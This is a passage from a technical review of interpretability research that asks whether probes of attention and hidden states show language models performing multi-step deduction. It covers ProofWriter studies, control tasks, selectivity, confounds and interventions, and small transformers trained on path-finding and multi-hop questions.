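Another problem is that the classifier can predict height at depth 1 by telling facts from rules, since the proof usually consists of a fact at height 0 and a rule at height 1. Facts are shorter, have a different form and come earlier in the prompt. A trained network's attention could easily reflect these differences whether or not the network applies the rule to the fact.

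The classifier may need very little information to score well. In the two-sentence theories, where it only had to tell one fact from one rule, it scored 100% even on the random network, which had learned nothing. The formula then gives 0/0, so the scores of 100 in the first row of the table don't measure improvement over the baseline. In larger theories the random network's height F1 drops to between 44% and 55%, which rules out the simplest cues but not those that only a trained network picks up. A better check would be to have the same classifier separate facts from rules among the sentences that the proof does not use. If it did equally well there, the height score would not be evidence about proofs. Hou and colleagues did not report this check.

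They also tried the probe on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions, with supporting statements in the prompt. For questions with depth-1 proofs, the useful-sentence score reached 97.49%, but LLaMA answered only 56.32% correctly, so attending to the right sentences evidently isn't enough to get the answer right.

### From layer 2 to the middle layers

To see when the information appears, Hou and colleagues ran the classifier on the first layer's attention alone, then on the first two layers together, and so on. In the 4-shot setting, the useful-sentence score stopped rising at layer 2. The height score climbed smoothly until the middle layers. The same pattern held for theories of 4 to 20 sentences.

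They also tracked each height separately, which in the code means separating the sentences at that height from all the sentences the proof does not use. Height 0 became detectable at layer 2 and height 1 in the middle layers. This is better evidence than the height score, because the theory contains other rules, so a probe can't identify the one the proof needs just by recognizing that it is a rule. The order also matches forward chaining, whereas a backward search would start with the rule whose conclusion matches the query.

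But the delay may have a simpler cause. "Fiona is cold" shares a name with the question, and the name could be easy to match in an early layer. To find the right rule, the model has to match the question to the last word of a longer sentence, among other rules with similar wording. The rule could therefore show up in a later layer than the fact even if the model never combined the two.

Using cumulative layers also makes the scores harder to interpret, because each added layer gives the classifier one more number per sentence. If every layer contained the same weak signal, combining more of them would still improve the score, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces noise. So a score that rises until the middle layers doesn't show that anything new happens in them.

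Hou and colleagues had also removed many layers before probing. Working from the top down, they turned off attention in one layer at a time and left it off if accuracy barely fell. This removed 13 of the 32 layers in the 4-shot setting, all in the upper half, and lowered accuracy by only about 2%. They removed 18 from the fine-tuned model. With most of the upper layers removed, the probe could hardly have found the rule there.

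The pruning result suggests that LLaMA has moved most of the necessary information between tokens by the middle of the network. The pruned layers still process each token separately, so they may contribute to the answer in other ways. The survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) instead describes the study as evidence of intricate reasoning in higher layers, and cites the RoBERTa probes of Pirozelli and colleagues in support. In those probes, the final answer became readable in the last few layers of a different kind of model, whereas Hou and colleagues place the last step they detect in the middle of LLaMA.

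### Does the answer depend on these patterns?

If the attention patterns reflect the model's reasoning, they should be clearer when its answers are right. Hou and colleagues drew 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 questions and compared LLaMA's accuracy on each sample with the two scores. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the height score (0.71) than with the useful-sentence score (0.27).

The code draws these samples from theories of all sizes. Since larger theories lower both accuracy and the height score, some of the 0.71 correlation may come from size. Size probably doesn't explain all of it, because the useful-sentence score falls even faster with size yet correlates only weakly with accuracy. That weak correlation fits poorly with the paper's account, though. If the model first finds the relevant sentences and then reasons from them, success at the first stage should also affect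 accuracy.

A related test altered one irrelevant sentence in each theory by wrapping it in "That … is false". Accuracy fell by around 10% in samples with height scores below 0.7 and rose by around 4% in samples with high scores. Hou and colleagues interpret this as greater robustness to noise in the high-scoring samples. The fall fits that interpretation, but the rise is strange because changing an irrelevant sentence shouldn't improve accuracy.

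Hou and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can't show that the model uses the information. Their causal test used a different model and task. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a 12-layer model, to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers, with a separate copy for each *k* from 1 to 8. They treated this as a two-step proof in which the model picks out the *k* smallest numbers and then selects the largest of those. The probe's scores for the first step ranged from 77% to 94% and were already high in the first layers. Its scores for the second step ranged from 88% to 98% but did not become high until layer 10.

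The researchers then removed attention heads. Some heads favoured numbers of a particular rank, such as the smallest, while others favoured particular positions in the list. Removing the 10% of heads most selective for rank reduced accuracy sharply, while removing the 40% most selective for position had little effect. So GPT-2 relies on attention to rank when it ranks numbers. The test doesn't establish that it works in two steps, because a one-step method would presumably need the same heads.

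A harder version with 64 numbers gives somewhat better evidence of two steps. As *k* increased to 32, accuracy fell to about 15%. The score for the second step dropped to zero at around *k* = 20, while the score for the first stayed above 30%. But this task doesn't involve facts and rules, and Hou and colleagues did not repeat the head-removal test with LLaMA on ProofWriter.

Without such a test, the ProofWriter results depend on how much attention weights can reveal by themselves. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative patterns did poorly on a diagnostic test, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how one defines the term. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*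 (2024), the dispute remains unresolved in theory.

A more specific limitation for deduction is that MechanisticProbe uses attention weights, which set how much one position takes from another, but not the separate vectors that carry the content. If the question's tokens draw heavily on the rule that cold people are green, they might be receiving the conclusion that Fiona is green or just the word "green", and the weight could be the same in both cases.

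### Why the proofs stop at depth 1

The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether the findings would hold on more complex or unusual inputs. Even within ProofWriter, Hou and colleagues left out every proof deeper than one step, about 30% of the data. LLaMA could have attempted these proofs, since it scored about 75% at depths 2 and 3 with four examples and 100% after fine-tuning.

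The labels were an obstacle because Hou and colleagues could not tell in which order the model used the sentences of a proof. Suppose a theory states that Erin is cold, that cold people are rough and that rough people are white. The dataset's proof that Erin is white starts with the fact that she is cold and applies the two rules in turn. A model could instead merge the rules into "cold people are white" and then apply the result to Erin, which uses the same sentences in a different order.

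They also removed questions with more than one proof in the dataset, so their labels describe a single path. *Beyond Accuracy* contrasts their result with work by Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found several pathways operating at once in LLaMA 2-7B when it reasons in writing. Both findings could be true, since MechanisticProbe has no label for a second path.

Restricting the proofs this way makes the labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases that could test whether deeper conclusions appear in later layers. A depth-1 proof has no intermediate conclusion, because its only deduction produces the query or the statement that contradicts it. In the Fiona example, the method covers "green" but none of the four conclusions that follow from it.

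## Checking a depth probe: controls and confounds

Zhong and colleagues trained a probe on ProofWriter that uses the hidden states of Qwen3 models to put the statements of a proof in roughly the right order. It worked best in the middle layers. This result would be little evidence that the models perform deduction if a probe could do nearly as well on a model that had deduced nothing. A probe's accuracy on such a model would depend on which cues in the text correlate with proof depth.

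### Cues that go along with depth

The most obvious cue is repetition. The theory about Fiona contains "Fiona is cold" word for word but none of the conclusions that follow from it, so a probe might identify the given fact even if the model has applied no rules.

Repetition only separates depth 0 from everything else, but it is worth more than one might expect. Zhong and colleagues score their probe by the rank correlation between the predicted and true order of the statements within each proof, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random ones. Take a proof of depth *d* that is a single chain starting from one given fact. A probe that puts the given fact first and orders the conclusions at random will average

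3 / (*d* + 2)

If it also has some cue to the final conclusion, so that it gets both ends right and only guesses the middle, the average rises to

6*d* / ((*d* + 1)(*d* + 2))

| Proof depth | Given fact first, rest random | Both ends right, middle random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

Fiona's theory happens to contain a cue to the final conclusion. Of the six attributes in her proof, "nice" is the only one that doesn't appear in any of the given facts. A probe that used only these two cues would average 0.71 on her proof and always identify the final conclusion correctly, without any information about the order of the steps in between.

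An attribute can also be a cue if it appears more often at certain depths. In Fiona's theory, no rule concludes that anyone is kind, so a true statement that someone is kind always has depth 0, while a true statement that someone is nice always has a depth of at least 1. ProofWriter's theories are random, so this should even out over the whole dataset, but that needs checking.

Larger theories can contain deeper proofs. A chain of five deductions about one person needs five different rules, so a theory with three rules can't contain such a chain. A probe that detected the theory's size could therefore predict depth better than chance, much as the number of rules predicted the answer in SimpleLogic.

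The number of facts about a person is a less obvious cue. The theory gives five facts about Erin, four about Dave, three about Gary and two about Fiona, and forward chaining derives in that same order that each of them is nice. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since there is less left to derive about someone when the theory states more about them.

The final confound is position in the text. Fiona's theory lists all its facts before its rules, so a statement that matches something early in the prompt is more likely to be a given fact. Position is a bigger problem when a probe reads conclusions from a written solution. Deeper conclusions usually come later there, so the probe could score well by estimating how far into the text each conclusion appears.

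### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that the probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. One of their examples was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe reads a word's hidden state and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always count as a preposition. Nothing about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

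Selectivity is the probe's score on the real task minus its score on the control task. These are the results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the spread of transformers:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

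Replacing the linear probe with the large non-linear one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the memorising task. The extra accuracy is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it more there. A study of deduction depends on comparing layers, so it needs a control score for each one. Without those scores, a change in the probe's accuracy on proof depth from layer to layer might only reflect how easily words can be identified.

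Copying this control directly to ProofWriter would not work well. It would give each attribute a random depth, so that "green" always counts as 3 and "nice" always as 0. But Fiona's theory has only seven attributes, and even a linear probe could probably memorise one label for each. The control score would then be high and the selectivity low, whatever the hidden states contained. Memorising is harder if each combination of name and attribute gets a random depth, so that, for example, "Fiona is green" always counts as 3 and "Gary is green" as 1.

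Even so, high selectivity doesn't rule out the cues described above. Suppose a probe only has to tell given facts from conclusions, with equal numbers of each, and scores 100% by detecting repetition. Repetition doesn't help on the control task, so if the probe memorises nothing, it scores 50% there. Its selectivity is then 50 points, even though no deduction has taken place. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That conclusion is too strong whenever some simpler property of the text correlates with the target.

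### Untrained networks and the dispute over control tasks

Another common baseline is an untrained network, like the one Hou and colleagues used for LLaMA. Hewitt and Liang ran their linear tagging probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. The probe's accuracy was 96.3%, close to its accuracy on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But the probe's selectivity was only 20.6 on the untrained network, more than ten points lower than on the second layer, which suggests that the layer had learned a good deal.

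The two baselines can also rank probes in opposite orders. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared three ways of reading parts of speech from GPT-2. Two were ordinary probes. The third was prompting, in which they trained a set of vectors placed before the input so that GPT-2 itself would produce the tag. The scores are in percent:

| Method | Real tags, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, trained | Random tags, untrained |
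|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 13.14 | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| Non-linear probe | 94.01 | 47.89 | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 38.84 | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Prompting looks like the most trustworthy method when tested on an untrained network, but the worst when judged by selectivity on the trained one. It gets almost nothing out of the untrained network, given that always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58% on the real task. On the trained network, its selectivity is 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the non-linear probe and 40.81 for the linear one.

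Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to control tasks' assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. All three methods do worse on random tags when the network is untrained, but if the assumption held, the probe should learn them about equally well from any network. The control score therefore depends both on the probe's capacity to memorise and on how easily it can identify the word from the hidden states.

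Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject selectivity as a goal. They see no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of memorising, and they recommend using the most accurate probe available. Alain and Bengio had pointed out that a network can't add information about its input. Pimentel and colleagues add that it doesn't lose any either, on the mild assumption that no two inputs produce the same hidden states. The hidden states of a whole sentence then contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would teach us about the language but nothing about the network.

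In place of control tasks they propose control functions, which strip something out of the hidden state so that one can measure what was lost:

gain = H(*T* | *c*(*R*)) − H(*T* | *R*)

Pimentel and colleagues replaced each of BERT's hidden states with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context, and estimated how much more uncertainty about the label remained. For labels describing how words depend on each other, this estimated gain from context was at most 12% of the total uncertainty. For parts of speech, BERT beat the fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages.

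*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another alternative, scoring a probe by how compactly it lets one encode the labels. A probe that must be complex or needs a lot of data to succeed scores worse, and the paper reports that the method works without tuning the probe for selectivity.

This dispute is easier to settle for proof depth than for grammar. The theory already determines every depth, so what matters is how easily a simple probe can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and leave it to others to define. Their control function is still useful because we can choose *c* to keep only the cues. If *c*(*R*) records only whether the statement repeats a sentence, which attribute it contains and how many facts the theory gives about that person, the gain is the information about depth that the hidden states contain beyond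 those cues.

### What the Qwen3 baselines exclude

Zhong and colleagues ran three baselines on Qwen3-14B. One gave the model only the statement, without the theory. Another replaced the hidden states with a bag of words, which records how often words occur but not their order. The last kept the hidden states but shuffled the depth labels.

All three controls did much worse than the main probe, whose rank correlation for depth peaks at roughly 0.8 or higher on the study's charts. Without the theory, the probe's correlation stays almost flat across the layers, at no more than about 0.35, although the probe picks out the final conclusion somewhat more often than chance. The bag-of-words control scores near chance, and the shuffled-label control scores near zero.

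These results make it unlikely that the probe mainly learned which attributes tend to occur at which depths, because that cue would still be present without the theory and would also be present in a bag of words.

The baselines do not test theory length or the number of rules, but the design of the probe takes care of them. The probe multiplies each hidden state *z* by a fixed set of weights *w*, and it learns from the difference between two statements *u* and *v* in the same proof:

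*w* · *z<sub>u</sub>* − *w* · *z<sub>v</sub>* = *w* · (*z<sub>u</sub>* − *z<sub>v</sub>*)

Anything that adds the same amount to every statement in the proof cancels out. This includes a signal for the length of the theory and, when every statement is about Fiona, a signal for the number of facts about her. The statement's position is also constant, because the prompt always puts it straight after the theory. These signals could confound a probe that predicted depth across different theories.

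The three baselines don't rule out the possibility that the main probe only detects whether the statement appears word for word in the theory. They would have performed just as poorly in that case. Without the theory, the statement has nothing to match. A weighted sum of word counts can't compare the statement with the theory. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection with repetition as well as with deduction.

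A probe powerful enough to do all the logic by itself would also fail to predict random labels. The collapse in accuracy under shuffled labels therefore doesn't confirm Zhong and colleagues' interpretation that the probe isn't relying on its own expressive power. A better reason to trust this probe is that it computes only a single weighted sum.

The baselines do show that Qwen3's hidden states combine the statement with the theory in some way that goes along with depth. Repetition may account for much of it. The score is an average over proofs, and on short proofs a probe can get close to 0.8, or past it, with the given fact alone or with both ends of the chain. On long proofs it would need something more. Zhong and colleagues also found that the probe's errors on deeper statements were lowest in later layers. Repetition can't explain this, since it treats every conclusion alike. (That result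 has its own weakness, because the ranking probe's scores have no fixed scale and may drift from layer to layer.)

### Removing a cue or holding it fixed

One response to a suspicious cue is to subtract it from the hidden states. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* did this for probes that read the hidden states of Qwen3-14B at layer 32 of 40 and perfectly distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems. The data had 250 problems of each type, and each type came from a different benchmark. A second probe necessarily identified the benchmark perfectly too, because problem type and benchmark always coincided.

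The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict each hidden state from three features of format: the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted these predictions from the hidden states. The probe for reasoning type scored about 33.5% on the remainder, where chance is 33.3%.

The data can't be used to distinguish reasoning type from format, although the paper concludes that format explains the entire separation. Each benchmark corresponds to one reasoning type, so subtracting the benchmark's effect also subtracts any real trace of different kinds of reasoning, and the separation was almost certain to drop. The paper concedes that the method may have removed genuine signal, but it didn't try the milder correction of subtracting only the number of options and the response length. It also reports that the number of options alone predicts the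 type 33.3% of the time, which looks odd because only the abductive problems have two options, so a sensible guess should be right 66.7% of the time.

Proof depth has the same problem at its lower end. If every depth-0 statement repeats a sentence and no deeper statement does, subtracting repetition also removes any real difference between given and derived statements. Comparing derived statements only with each other avoids this, because repetition doesn't vary among them.

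Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, controlled more carefully for their main confound, position. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out solutions to problems from 25 tasks. They then copied the hidden state of each written token, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer directly. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the copied state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

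They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, so chance is 0.5. The complication is that states early in a solution recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could do well by working out a token's position and guessing accordingly, so they trained control probes on two altered sets of labels:

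| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One fixed random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The fixed random labels test how well a probe can identify positions and memorise a label for each. Selectivity against this control averages 0.221 for LLaMA and 0.197 for Qwen. The shuffled labels preserve the true success rate at each position but randomise which questions succeed. A probe can then gain only by learning the success rates, which adds about 0.05 for LLaMA and 0.03 for Qwen. Selectivity against the shuffled labels averages 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, and it is positive for all 50 combinations of task and model.

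Position explains little of the probe's success. But the shuffle also breaks the link between label and question, so a probe that only recognised easy questions would pass this test too.

A depth study could use the method by shuffling depth labels only among statements that have the same cues. In Fiona's proof, "cold" would keep depth 0 because it is the only repeated sentence, while the other five statements would swap depths at random. A probe that relied only on repetition would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, giving a selectivity of zero. Shuffling all the labels, as Zhong and colleagues did, would hide the probe's reliance on repetition.

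### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe might pass all these checks and still detect something that plays no part in the model's answer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for a property, delete from the hidden states the direction that the probe reads, and repeat until no linear probe can find the property. Then they let the model continue from the altered states and compare its output with its output after random directions are deleted. In BERT, a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much deleting that property hurt the model's predictions.

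Depth is especially awkward to test by deletion. A model that chains rules must use the fact that Fiona is red to conclude that she is nice, but it has no obvious need for the fact that deriving "red" took four steps. The model might therefore still be deducing even if deleting depth left its answers unchanged. Deleting the intermediate conclusion that Fiona is red would be a more informative test.

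Random directions are an important comparison in any such intervention. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* describes an attempt to correct wrong answers by pushing Qwen3-14B's hidden states from the average for one reasoning type towards the average for another. This corrected 40.0% of the problems. Random pushes of the same size corrected 31.7% on average, and five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. Without this comparison, the 40.0% might have looked like good evidence that the model uses the distinction between reasoning types. The test had at most 15 problems, though, so it could easily have missed a modest real effect.

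Mehrafarin and Konstas obtained a much larger effect. For each question, they averaged the recovering states and rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to match the average's direction. LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46% to 80%. Rotating it towards the average of the failed states lowered accuracy to 9%. These directions evidently affect the answer, but some of the gain comes from selection, because the researchers chose the recovering states by checking them against the correct answers. When they averaged the directions across all the questions in a task, accuracy did not improve.

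They also found that a probe's weights are a poor guide to where to intervene. The typical cosine between the weights and the actual difference between recovering and failed states was only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A classifier can use some of its weights to cancel out noise. Deleting only the direction of a depth probe's weights could therefore leave most of the relevant difference in place.

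A non-linear probe can detect information that a linear probe misses, but it can also score well without revealing much about the model. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence depends on which, a non-linear probe scored 92.3% and a simpler one 89.0%. But the non-linear probe scored 93.0% on the control task, so its 92.3% is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that the problem extends to interventions. The paper studies methods that translate a network's hidden states into the variables of a proposed algorithm, then test whether changing a variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed the test perfectly on a task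 they couldn't do. On ProofWriter, one could therefore use a flexible enough probe to "find" forward chaining in a model that does none.

### Controls for a proof-depth probe

Small edits to the theory can separate deduction from most of the cues. Suppose a probe reads the forward depth of "Fiona is red" and "Fiona is nice". Adding a single fact about Fiona changes these depths by different amounts:

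| Added fact | Depth of "Fiona is red" | Depth of "Fiona is nice" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| "Fiona is round" | 4 | 5 |
| "Fiona is young" | 3 | 4 |
| "Fiona is smart" | 1 | 2 |

The three edited theories have the same number of sentences and the same number of facts about Fiona, and none of them contains either conclusion. Repetition and length therefore can't explain a difference between them. If the model deduces, the probe's readings should follow the table, and each conclusion should become decodable in an earlier layer when its depth falls. If the model only checks whether a rule's condition appears in the theory, then for "Fiona is red" it would respond to "Fiona is smart", because smart people are red, but it shouldn't respond to "Fiona is young".

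The other controls apply to the whole dataset:

| Control | Result if the model deduces |
|---|---|
| Train and test on conclusions only, leaving out given facts | The probe still puts depths 1 to 5 in order, and deeper conclusions become decodable in later layers |
| Train the same kind of probe on the cues alone: repetition, attribute, position, and the numbers of facts and rules | It does clearly worse than the probe on hidden states, including on data rebalanced to weaken the cues |
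| Shuffle depth labels among statements with the same cues | The score drops to what the cues alone can achieve |
| Give each combination of name and attribute a fixed random depth | The score is low in every layer and does not rise where the real score rises |
| Use an untrained network with the same architecture | The probe does no better than the cues, and deeper conclusions do not appear later |
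| Pair each statement with a theory from another puzzle of similar length | The probe can no longer recover the original order |
| Replace "Fiona is cold" with "Fiona is round" | A probe for truth no longer reads "green", "young", "smart", "red" or "nice" as provable for Fiona |

Testing whether the model uses the information the probe decodes would also require intervening on the hidden states. A second theory could change one word, so that "All smart people are red" becomes "All smart people are round". Fiona is then still green, young and smart, but no longer red or nice. One would run the model on the original theory with the query "Fiona is nice", find where "Fiona is red" becomes decodable, and replace that hidden state with its counterpart from the second theory. The answer should change from "true" to "false". The same replacement should not affect the answer to "Fiona is young",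 which doesn't depend on her being red, and random changes of equal size should affect neither answer. The replacement should also stop working in later layers, once the model has concluded that Fiona is nice and no longer uses "Fiona is red".

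## Small transformers trained on chains: steps matched to layers

Researchers have run interventions much like this one on small transformers that they trained from scratch. This lets them control which facts the model sees and which shortcuts the data allows, and small networks are easier to analyze. In two of these studies, they matched reasoning steps to particular layers. Both studies use chains, where each step depends on only one earlier step, so the problems are simpler than ProofWriter's.

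### Finding a path through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a model to find paths in trees. Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in shuffled order, then names a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

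In one example, the root is 10, the goal is 9 and the correct path is 10 → 3 → 1 → 15 → 9. Node 10 has two children, 3 and 14, and nothing about the edge from 10 to 3 shows that it leads to 9. To write "3", the model must look several edges ahead in a single pass. Searching up from the goal is easier than searching down from the root, because every node has only one parent, so the search never branches.

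The network is a GPT-type model with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ such trees, so the network could not have memorised them all.

Layer 1 does the preparation. Each edge takes up two tokens, and the attention head copies the first node into the hidden state of the second, which then holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses the next node. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node most recently copied there, and adds that edge's starting node:

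| Layer | Node copied to the last position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (the goal) |
| 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 (the root) |

The last position now holds the whole path, including the node that follows the root. With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges this way.

Linear probes support the account of layer 1. At an edge's second token, the probe's F1 score for the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it. At the first token, the score reached only 0.19, as expected, because that token can't attend to the one after it.

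For the later layers, Brinkmann and colleagues used causal scrubbing, a stricter variant of activation patching. If the head in layer 4 contributes only the node three edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node there. When they swapped head outputs between such trees, the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges. An ordinary patch that spoils the answer shows that a head matters, while this test also shows that the model uses little of the head's output beyond the predicted node.

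The network works through the path step by step, but in the reverse of the order that the layer-by-layer hypothesis predicts. Node 15 is three edges from the root and node 3 is only one, yet node 15 reaches the last position two layers earlier. Even if a probing study of ProofWriter found that deeper conclusions did not appear later, the model might still be chaining rules backwards from the query.

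### Paths longer than the layers allow

The model also handles paths of more than five edges, but it needs other methods to do so. One is to run the same backward search in parallel at several positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. These tokens are either commas or tokens whose content layer 1 has already copied elsewhere, so the model can use their positions as scratch space. If a register token holds A → E → B and the last position holds B → C → G, the model can join the two and move up several edges at once.

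The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on it. Instead, each register has a usual starting node. The register at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, but starts from another node if node 6 is a leaf or has not yet appeared.

A linear probe recovered the expected stretches from the registers after layer 4 with an F1 score of 92.82%. Patching gave better evidence that the model uses these stretches. Replacing the registers' states with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

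When neither method is enough, the model makes an informed guess. Its last two layers identify the children of the current node and favour those that are not leaves. A probe for these children scored 0 after layer 4, 47.88% after layer 5 and 98.20% after layer 6. The guess is often right because a long path uses most of the 16 nodes and few remain for side branches, so a wrong child is usually a leaf. The 99.7% accuracy therefore comes from a mix of backward search, joined fragments and guessing, and a good score on long paths doesn't mean that the model traced them edge by edge.

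The setting is also easier than ordinary text. Each node has one token for when it starts an edge and another for when it ends one, and Brinkmann and colleagues analysed in detail only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards.

### Questions of up to four hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model learns the facts during training from short profiles of invented people. The prompt does not contain them, so the model must retrieve a fact from its weights at each hop. The larger of two datasets has 500 people in five groups of 100, and each of its 20 relations links a person to someone in the next group. The training data includes every fact but only some of the questions, and the test uses questions left out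 of training.

The models could learn to answer 4-hop questions perfectly, but only with a great deal of data. The table shows the smallest amount tested that gave more than 80% accuracy:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

When the number of 4-hop questions was halved to one million, accuracy was only 6.3%. On the smaller dataset, with 250 people and 10 relations, the models needed 4,000, 20,000 and 80,000 questions. The number needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of hops, though more slowly than the number of possible questions.

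The 4-hop task needs so many training questions because of the number of ways to combine relations, not the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough. Introducing the hops gradually also reduced the number needed. A model that began with 2-hop questions, then added 3-hop and finally 4-hop ones, needed 100,000 4-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones instead of two million.

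To locate the steps, they probed the model trained on two million 4-hop questions at every layer and token for the person reached at each hop. The probes consistently recovered all four people only from the last token before the answer, and scored low on the other tokens.

They then patched that last token. Suppose one question's chain runs from Jennifer through Robert, Emma and Liam to Lisa, and another question's chain is the same except that it has Adam in place of Robert. Copying the second question's hidden state into the first replaces Robert with Adam. The swap should usually make the answer wrong, but only if it happens before the model has reached Emma.

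Swapping the first-hop person had its strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in higher layers. Swapping the second-hop person mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and later hops followed the same pattern in deeper layers. Other patches suggest that the model starts to read the fourth relation in the question only at layer 4. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, including the loss of effect once the model has moved to the next hop. Pretrained models sometimes break this order.

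### How many layers does each hop need?

Yao and colleagues conclude that the layer count must grow linearly with the number of hops. They trained shallower models on the smaller dataset, using the amounts of data that were enough for 12 layers, and obtained these accuracies in percent:

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 96 | 97 | 100 |
| 3 | 13 | 55 | 100 | 100 |
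| 4 | 25 | 38 | 83 | 95 |

For 90% accuracy, the models need three, four and five layers, one more per hop. For 80%, the threshold Yao and colleagues use for their data requirements, the models need three, four and four. We can't tell from these figures whether the number of layers needed grows linearly with the number of hops or more slowly.

The paper also proves a lower bound on the layer count *L* for *k* hops:

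*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

where *p* is the number of bits per number, *d* the length of a hidden state and *H* the number of heads per layer. In the questions, the relations come before the name. Everything the model has worked out about the relations must therefore pass through attention to the last few tokens, which can carry at most 4*LpdH* bits. Since *k* relations can combine in exponentially many different ways, the number of bits needed grows with *k*. The proof assumes that the attention pattern doesn't depend on whom the question is about.

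The bound is far too weak to explain the experiments. The 12-layer model has *d* = 768 and *H* = 12, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula would not require a second layer until a question had more than a million hops. The patching results are much better evidence that this model does its hops in successive layers, but they don't show that every model must do so.

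### Joining links instead of following them

Consider a chain of eight links, A → B, B → C and so on up to H → I. A model could follow it forwards from A, as the multi-hop model does, or backwards from I, as the tree model does. Either way it needs eight rounds if it handles one link at a time. But it could also join neighbouring links all along the chain at once:

| Round | Forwards from A | Backwards from I | Joining neighbours |
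|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B | H → I | A → C, C → E, E → G, G → I |
| 2 | A → C | G → I | A → E, E → I |
| 3 | A → D | F → I | A → I |
| 4 to 8 | A → E, …, A → I | E → I, …, A → I | already finished |

Joining takes three rounds because the stretches double in length each time. A chain of *k* links takes log₂ *k* rounds, rounded up, so 100 links take seven.

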